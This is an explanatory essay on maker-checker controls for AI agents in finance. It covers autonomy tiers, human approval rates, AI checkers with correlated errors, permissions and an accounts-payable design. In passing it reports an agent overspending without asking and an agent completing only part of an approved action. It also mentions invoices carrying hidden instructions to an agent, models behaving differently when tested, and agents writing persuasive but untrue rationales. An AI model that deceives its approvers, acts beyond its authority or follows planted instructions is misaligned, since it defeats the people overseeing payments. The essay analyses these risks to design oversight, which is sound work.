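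Hsu and colleagues propose a standard five-tier description of how much an agent may do without a person. Hsu was formerly acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks.

| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests | Does the task |
| T1 | Helps with single actions | Starts each action |
| T2 | Carries out a task with several steps | Approves every material action |
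| T3 | Handles the whole task | Steps in when the agent asks for help |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits | Hears about problems afterwards |

T2 is maker-checker, but it improves on many approval screens by requiring that the person approving an action see exactly what it will affect. In a loan example, the agent gathers an applicant's details but stops before it changes anything in the bank's systems. T4 is closer to straight-through processing, as in software that accepts or refuses card payments within milliseconds.

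Under T3, the agent decides when to call in the checker. Hsu and colleagues say the risk lies in this handover. An agent that is wrong but confident may not ask for help, just as the trader at Citi saw no reason to ask anyone about the $444 billion basket.

Their scheme is still a proposal in a working draft. An older design, in Kurz and Magg's *Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance* (2025), also requires dual control before an agent places an order. All four designs can ensure that an approval takes place, but Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the record of an approval cannot show whether the approver understood the decision.

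### How often people say yes

There seem to be no published figures on how often people approve payments that agents propose. The closest figures come from programming. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests.

This figure is ambiguous, like a bank checker's rejection rate. The agent may mostly request sensible actions, or users may have stopped reading the requests.

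Some users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong, which could be a better use of their attention than answering every request.

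That approach suits programming better than payments. A programmer can usually undo a bad change to a file, but a manager who interrupts an agent after it has paid a thief is too late to stop the payment.

Hsu and colleagues would treat "reflexive acceptance" in the approval logs as proof that no person is really checking a T2 agent. Logs can reveal the worst cases, such as a manager who approves 40 payments in a minute, but they are less helpful when a manager spends two minutes on each payment without opening the invoice. A company could learn more by recording which documents the manager opened, or by planting errors as the hospital researchers did.

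## Can one AI model check another's work?

A manager who gets 40 payment requests an hour from an AI agent cannot read them all. One proposal is to have a second AI model check them. For example, the first model would read a laundry's invoice and prepare an £18,400 payment, and the second would approve or refuse it. The finance manager would see only the payments on which the two models disagreed.

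Software developers have already borrowed the banking term. Microsoft's tutorial *Use group chat orchestration* describes a "maker-checker loop" in which one agent proposes something and another reviews it, repeatedly, until the result is satisfactory. COSO, a group of five accounting and finance associations, publishes an internal control framework that many companies follow. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) lists "multi-model validation", which compares the outputs of independent models, as one of the leading ways to check an AI system's work.

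### Speed, cost and attention

A model can read an invoice within seconds at any hour, even when the hotel's manager is on a plane. A cheaper check is also worth making on smaller payments. In the earlier example, a person's $4 check broke even on a payment of about $5,600. If a model caught as many errors for 5 cents, its check would break even at about $70.

A model's attention does not fade towards the end of a long list. If the company gives it access, a model can also open every invoice, order and delivery record, including those that a manager's approval screen leaves out. But COSO tells companies to treat a model's outputs as claims that need validation, because they can be "confidently wrong", and a checking model's approval is also an output.

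### What makes a checker independent

In Microsoft's tutorial, the developer creates all the agents through one connection to an AI service, gives them different names and instructions, and collects their output in a single conversation. The checker can therefore be the same model as the maker, reading the same text, which resembles a clerk approving their own payment under a second login.

A more independent checker would run on a different model, use different evidence and have separate permissions. It would also have no stake in completing the payment, and a named person would answer for its decisions. A different model is probably the easiest of these to arrange, and researchers have measured how much it helps.

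### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing would have given 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

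Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. If a hotel upgraded both its models, they might therefore make fewer errors overall but have a larger share of the remaining errors in common.

Later studies found similar overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

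Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the problem for payments, because they offer only a few ways to be wrong. Two models that misread an amount on an invoice might well give different figures, which would alert the manager. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems without answer options. All the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The expected rate, based on how often pairs of models failed together, was 2.3%. The answer key may be wrong for some of those 17, and the models may have given different wrong answers.

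*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to approving a payment. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer for each pair.

The nine-member panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member's 71.8%. Judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine members agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of these errors are defensible. Models should do better on a clear invoice.

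Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of n models is worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Kohli measured 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.6.

A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product labels for online shops. Together, the judges were worth only about 2.6 votes, but the panel did better than any single judge.

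### How much a different model helps

The clearest gain comes from having a different model do the checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that self-checking achieved little, because models often favoured solutions that resembled their own reasoning. A checker from another model family was often more useful, and this advantage grew as models became stronger.

In one study, choosing a checker from a different model family made little difference to how often both models accepted a false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models that anyone can download, using two methods to estimate each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity. By one method, pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims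 that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By the other method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The benefit was small partly because shared errors also depend on each model's accuracy. A weaker checker can miss more errors than a stronger one, even if it is less similar to the model it checks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also found modest gains from choosing a panel for variety. On one hard multiple-choice test, this reduced wrong majority answers from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions.

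Many invoices arrive as scans, so a model has to read them as images. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models answered questions about images, and a vote among them beat the best single model by only 0.41 percentage points. On some questions, several models from one family made the same mistake and outvoted the best model's correct answer.

### What shared mistakes do to a second check

Suppose one model wrongly accepts a share p₁ of bad invoices and another accepts a share p₂. Gorbett and colleagues give the share that both accept:

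p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In this example, the hotel receives 1,000 invoices that it should refuse. The model that prepares payments would accept 100 of them, and the checker would accept 50 of the same 1,000. The table shows how many both would accept at different correlations between their errors.

| Correlation between their errors | Bad invoices that both accept | Disagreements the manager sees |
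|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 140 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 114 |
| 0.4 | 31 | 88 |
| 0.69, the highest possible here | 50 | 50 |

If the two models' errors are independent, the checker cuts the bad payments from 100 to 5. At a correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli measured, 31 get through. The manager's queue also gets shorter as the correlation rises, so a pair of models that make the same mistakes could look more reliable than a pair that don't.

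In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, disagreement between two models exposed only about 40% of the better model's errors. That figure is based on the models' internal activity, so it may differ for written answers.

To find errors that both models miss, someone has to check payments that both approved. If one in 1,000 of these is wrong, the company must check about 3,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours. Planting known errors would be quicker, but it tests the models only on mistakes that somebody thought of.

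Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The company asks each model whether the invoice exceeds the order, and separately whether it does not. If both models answer yes to both questions, each has made at least one mistake. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. The check misses errors when both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

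### Two models and one false invoice

Suppose a thief sends the hotel an invoice with the laundry's name, the usual £18,400 and the thief's own account number. The first model copies the details correctly into the payment. The second compares the payment with the same invoice and finds that everything matches. Neither has misread anything, so better models or a third reader would reach the same result.

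This is a common-cause error, and the remedy is to give the checker different evidence. The checker could compare the account number with the supplier's master record, and the quantity with housekeeping's count of clean sheets. If the account number has changed, the checker needs a record of a call-back. Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that, for AI payment approvers, independent sources of evidence mattered more than the number of approvals.

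The company should also hide the first model's conclusion until the second has reached its own. Otherwise the second check is "primed", like many double-checks by nurses.

### Permissions, incentives and an owner

Two models add little protection if both act through the same login. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns against an AI that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments, which would undo the segregation of duties. The maker should be able to draft a payment but not approve it, and the checker should be able to approve or refuse the payment but not edit it. Neither should be able to change supplier records.

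The people who set up the models need separate duties too. COSO advises companies not to let the same person configure an AI system and approve its outputs. Someone who could do both might loosen the checker's rules and then approve the payments it let through.

A company that builds both agents on one platform can accidentally give them the same excessive permissions. Hsu and colleagues point out that an overly broad permissions template would affect every agent on the platform, and a review of one agent's own settings might not reveal the problem.

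A company can bias an AI checker towards completing payments even though the checker earns no commission, for example by instructing it to avoid delays or by choosing the version that clears the most invoices. A maker-checker loop that repeats until the checker approves also favours approval. If the checker passes a bad payment 5% of the time and the maker submits it five times, the chance it gets through rises to 23%, assuming each review is independent. The company could limit this risk by sending the payment to a person after the second refusal.

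The hotel also needs someone to answer for payments that both models approve. COSO says each AI tool should have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is responsible for its results. If that owner's bonus depended on processing invoices quickly, the owner would have the personal interest in completing payments that the checker was supposed to lack.

### AI checkers and fixed rules

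Many payment checks don't need a second model. An ordinary program can carry out a three-way match and compare the account number with the one on file. It gives the same answer every time and isn't prone to the same misreadings as a language model. COSO advises companies to consider whether generative AI is the right tool, since fixed automation is sometimes more reliable and less risky.

| Question about the laundry's invoice | Fixed rule | AI checker |
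|---|---|---|
| Is the account number the one on file? | Reliable | Usually right, but could misread a digit |
| Does the quantity match the delivery? | Reliable if staff entered the count in the system | Can also read a scanned delivery note |
| Does the contract allow this surcharge? | Only if someone has programmed the terms | Can read the contract, but may misinterpret it |
| Has a thief changed the account number on file? | No help without another record | No help without another record |

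Language models have an advantage when the data is untidy. In the Federal Reserve paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared them with the usual algorithms for judging whether two names and addresses are similar. On average, the models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best algorithm and raised the detection rate by 11%. Smaller models did about as well as larger ones.

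Sanctions screening is hard to do with fixed rules because it has to allow for different spellings. A model has much less to add when checking account numbers, which either match or don't. Allen and Hatfield also expect that cost and delay will limit the use of models on fast, high-volume payments, and that banks will need to combine methods in tiers. For example, a bank could run a quick algorithm on every payment and use a model only to examine possible matches.

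The hotel could divide the work similarly. A model would extract the details from the invoice, and fixed rules would compare them with the order, the delivery record and the supplier's file. A second model would read only what the rules cannot handle, such as the contract. The manager would see any mismatch, even if both models approved the payment.

COSO gives an example of this approach in reconciliation. An AI agent posts a match automatically only if its confidence is above a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough information to judge it. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then check a sample of the results.

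## Does the record in finance support mandatory human sign-off for AI agents?

The record in finance supports requiring a person to approve some of an agent's actions, such as a change to a supplier's bank details, but not all of them. Banks kept a second approver for some payments and stopped reviewing most of the others, so people with different plans for AI agents can cite the same history. Some want a person to approve every consequential action, and others would rely on limits and audits. A third group would decide whether an action needs approval based on its amount, reversibility and novelty.

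### Approval for every consequential action

A company that requires two people to approve a large wire applies the rule even to clerks it trusts, and supporters of mandatory approval see no reason to trust an agent more. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling companies' AI systems, can suspend high-value transactions and irreversible operations until a person authorises them. This is maker-checker in substance, because the agent can start an operation but only the company can authorise it. If nobody answers in time, the software cancels the action or keeps holding it.

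According to Okta's *Securing AI in a highly regulated industry with Paysafe's Chief Architect*, Amar Akshat, chief architect at the payments company Paysafe, considers human oversight essential for high-stakes decisions, "every time a dollar value is involved". PYMNTS's *i2c* (2026) reports that Matt Pearce of the payment technology company i2c expects people to keep reviewing high-stakes exceptions for another three to five years.

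The best argument for this view is that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. A limit stops only the mistakes somebody foresaw, whereas a person can refuse an action because it makes no sense. It is also worth spending five minutes of a manager's time to avoid a loss that could close the company.

The more careful supporters of mandatory sign-off want better approvals as well as more of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that actions with greater consequences need stronger authorisation "with fewer shared failure modes", because checks that rely on the same data or the same mistaken assumption can fail together. Citibank's three approvers in the Revlon case would not have met that standard, because they all made the same mistaken assumption.

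*To stop scammers banks should offer dual approval of transactions*, an opinion piece in American Banker, suggests extending second approval to consumers by having an independent company review their larger transactions and accept liability for scam losses on those it approves. Because the company would lose money if it approved carelessly, it would have a stronger reason to read each payment than most managers have.

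### Nadella's insider-risk argument

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (10 October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compares AI models with powerful employees. He argues that companies should treat a model as an insider risk even if it isn't malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Companies give models their most sensitive data and let them act, even though engineers can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data the way they could trace an older program's behaviour to particular code.

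He proposes handling models much as companies handle people with that much access. A company establishes each model's identity, limits its permissions and keeps a record of its actions that nobody can alter. These controls are outside the model, in line with a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. No model is solely responsible for verifying its own work, and an authorised person can stop any model mid-task.

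Nadella repeated the argument at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney in November. Commenting on that event in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) adds that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and authority are separate.

The Barings case supports both of them, since Leeson's apparent talent was no reason to let him keep the records of his own trades.

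But Nadella doesn't ask for a person to approve each action. He warns companies against simply accepting or rejecting what an opaque system proposes, which is all that many approval screens let a person do. His principles therefore suit a company that relies on limits and audits at least as well as one that has a person approve every payment. Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so it would gain if companies took his advice.

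### Limits and audits instead of approval

The case for automatic controls starts with the speed of AI agents. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden (2026) called relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic". She raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. She also worried that agents at different firms might react alike to the same event and make a fall in prices worse. An approver at one firm could find nothing wrong with that firm's order, because the danger would come from all the orders together.

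Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, proposes such controls for agents that spend money. Denton works on payments at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity. Under his proposals, companies might have to register their agents' wallets, and regulators could cap each wallet's spending, flag unusual activity and cut off an agent in an emergency. Payments suit this approach because they are numerical and pass through a few large firms that can see and block them. If fears about agents prove exaggerated, regulators can loosen the caps.

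The strongest evidence for automatic controls comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from the company's programming agent. Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, in which researchers replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check would have blocked 89% of the same commands.

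| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automatic check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the check missed, but would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the check's. The commands the check missed were apparently also harder for people to catch.

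Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains some of their failures, but even fresh testers missed about five in six. They were working on someone else's project in a test environment and had little to lose, so a finance manager with a few large payments to read might do much better. Anthropic, which sells the product, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

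Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agrees that the automatic check is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that it still lets 11% of dangerous actions through, and he would rather run agents that have no access to harmful tools or data.

Mandatory approval can reduce supervision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned off approval requests, often to avoid answering hundreds per session. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic researchers who expect that requiring approval of every action will create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, because its product would be more convenient without such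 a rule.

### Approval by amount, reversibility and novelty

A third group would reserve human review for actions that are large, hard to undo or unfamiliar, because people can read only so many requests carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* takes this approach and leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules. It also recommends capping each reviewer's workload and, when requests exceed the cap, slowing the agents down or adding reviewers.

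*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sorting process in which software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. An action that nobody anticipated therefore goes to a person by default.

The number of requests might be manageable if people had to approve only actions that were irreversible, very large or unfamiliar. Cosmic, a software company, relays Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, or about eight in every 1,000. Reversible actions that were very large or unfamiliar would add to that number. Only 4% of the recorded tool uses were in finance and accounting, so the share of irreversible actions may differ there.

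People also seem more willing to disagree when asked about something substantial. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that people read plans, but the 39% doesn't measure danger averted, because a rejected plan may only have needed a small change. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* therefore favours showing the user a whole plan for approval before a long task, though a user can't approve steps the agent hasn't yet planned.

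Someone still has to decide what counts as novel or reversible. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, considered an action's consequences as well as its type. The study suggests that approval requests should show how easily the user could undo the action. Novelty is harder to show. KfW's payment to Lehman Brothers was a routine one to a regular trading partner, and only the news that weekend was unusual. An agent that judged novelty by comparing the payment with earlier ones would have sent it.

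### How closely an agent's action resembles a payment

A checker can usually compare a payment's payee, account number, amount and date with the correct details, such as the £18,400 a hotel owes its laundry. An agent's action may have no correct answer to compare it with. In one example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an agent requests approval to run a file called "setup.py", which looks routine but could contain any instructions.

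This difference weakens the case for approving individual actions, because the approver may not understand what they are agreeing to. It also weakens the case for limits. A commentator writing as meelod points out in *Useful Is Not Governable* that a trading algorithm usually works in a bounded environment, where it places and cancels orders, while an agent may do many kinds of work. A company can cap an order at $4 billion, but it can't set a numerical limit that would catch a damaging email. Willison's preference for withholding dangerous tools is attractive here, because an agent that can do only a few simple things is easier for people and software to check.

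Individually harmless actions can also add up to a harmful one, and in areas other than payments there is rarely a running total that would reveal it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a review screen that shows what the pending action would complete. People using it decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions than people who read the same evidence in a log, but the study was small, so the difference in approvals is uncertain. If such screens work, they strengthen the case for human approval at the step that completes a harmful sequence.

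When a manager releases a payment, the bank normally sends exactly that payment. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) used 3,300 approval episodes to test whether approvals control agents as reliably. In its example, an officer approves the cancellation of two military strikes, but the agent cancels only one and asks for approval again while the other remains active. The software that schedules the agent's work can lose an approved action, or the model can leave it out. Until a company makes sure its agents do exactly what was approved, requiring more approvals will achieve less than it would at a bank.

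A clerk who steals may lose a job or go to prison, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an AI "is not sanctionable" and can't answer for what it does. The company therefore can't rely on fear of punishment to restrain the agent, which is a reason for stronger outside controls. But for the same reason, an approver can't deter the agent, and deterring dishonest clerks is part of what makes a second approval worth its cost. With an agent as the maker, the approver would have to justify that cost by catching errors, and the evidence on people's ability to do so is discouraging.

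Supervision might still affect how an agent behaves. Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. If an agent behaved better when people were watching, a clean record under close supervision would be a poor reason to remove the supervision.

The speed of AI agents weakens the case for approving each action, as Knight Capital's 4 million trades showed, but strengthens the case for approving changes to the agent itself, because one bad instruction can produce thousands of bad actions. An agent that repeats its mistakes is also easier to audit. If it makes the same mistake on 5% of invoices, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one, whereas a clerk's rare slips take thousands of checks to find. Sampling prevents losses only if someone checks the sample before the invoices are paid.

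Agents can also write fluent reasons for whatever they propose. The Revlon approvers trusted a colleague's summary that was sincere but wrong, and an agent can attach an equally convincing one to every payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats relying on the model to be truthful about its intent when authorising actions as a weak point in most current systems. Approval is much more useful if the manager first sees the invoice and the delivery record, from a source the agent can't edit, than if the manager reads only the agent's explanation.

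A bank that makes a mistaken payment can find it in a ledger, ask for the money back and turn to some rules about who bears the loss. A company whose AI agent emails a confidential file to a stranger may have none of these options. Auditors can then do little more than describe the damage, so prior approval is more valuable for such actions than for payments.

Even for payments, liability rules are less settled when an agent is involved. Denton mentions a journalist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that users often define an agent's authority vaguely, so a customer who regrets a purchase can plausibly argue that the agent exceeded it. Asking for consent before each purchase would reduce such disputes but make the product less attractive. Reducing disputes is a good commercial reason for approval,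 but clicking "yes" settles the dispute equally well whether or not the customer has read the request.

### An accounts-payable agent

Suppose the hotel gives an agent the clerk's job. The limits are the illustrative ones used earlier, and a company with more cash or more trustworthy suppliers could raise them.

| Action | Control | What the agent can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Automatic permission | Read the invoice inbox, orders and delivery records |
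| Draft a payment | Automatic permission | Prepare any payment, but not send it |
| Pay a known supplier up to £5,000 | Limit and overnight delay | Pay up to £20,000 a week in total |
| Pay a known supplier more than £5,000 | Human approval | Draft the payment |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Human approval after a call-back | Submit the request |
| Raise its own spending limit | Human approval | Submit the request |

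Reading an invoice changes nothing, and the agent does it too often for anyone to approve each time. But a thief may hide instructions to the agent inside an invoice. Asking the manager to approve the reading wouldn't prevent this, since the manager would have to read the invoice too. The hotel should instead require anything the agent does after reading to pass a separate check.

**Drafting payments.** A draft moves no money, and the hotel loses only the time it takes to delete a bad one. Fixed rules can check each draft before the manager sees it. The software should stop the agent from drafting more large payments than the manager has time to read, or the manager will start approving them unread.

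When an agent overpays a regular supplier, the supplier will probably return the money, so the break-even rule allows a fairly high limit. If someone reconciles the account every Friday, the weekly cap limits a faulty agent to £20,000 in payments without human approval between checks.

A delay does little harm here, because most invoices aren't due for weeks. The agent could schedule each payment for the following afternoon, and the manager could cancel it from a list that morning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a cancellation window of about 30 seconds for medium-risk actions, which is too short for anyone to check an invoice.

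The laundry's £18,400 bill is large enough to need the manager's approval, though it is familiar enough that one might skip it. The manager should still approve it, because it arrives once a month and takes five minutes to check, and losing the money would hurt the hotel badly.

A rule based only on the payment amount would let an agent change a supplier's bank details, because no money moves at that point. But the change would redirect every later payment to that supplier. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* recommends independent confirmation of every such change, whether the request came from a person, an email or an agent. Eftsure sells payment security, but the frauds described earlier support its advice. Someone at the hotel should make the call-back and record it. The agent's own statement that it had confirmed the change would not be enough, because a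 fraudulent email could have manipulated the agent.

The agent's login should not be able to change the agent's limits, supplier list or permissions, because every other control in the table depends on this restriction. Two administrators should have to agree to any increase.

The agent may have a good reason to ask, for example if the boiler fails and a replacement costs £30,000. The manager can approve that one payment and leave the limit unchanged. NHIMG, a site about managing software identities, similarly advises attaching approval to a single transaction or a strictly bounded series, never to everything an agent does in a session.

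If the hotel receives 250 invoices a month and 20 exceed the limit, the manager spends about 100 minutes approving payments instead of 21 hours. That leaves time for a few calls to suppliers and for the morning lists, though the manager may not use it well. Eftsure warns that when automation works reliably, people gradually stop examining the evidence behind its recommendations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what they catch when they have plenty of time. If the manager misses an altered account number only on busy days, the hotel needs to reduce the workload. If it happens on quiet days too, the screen probably isn't showing the right evidence.
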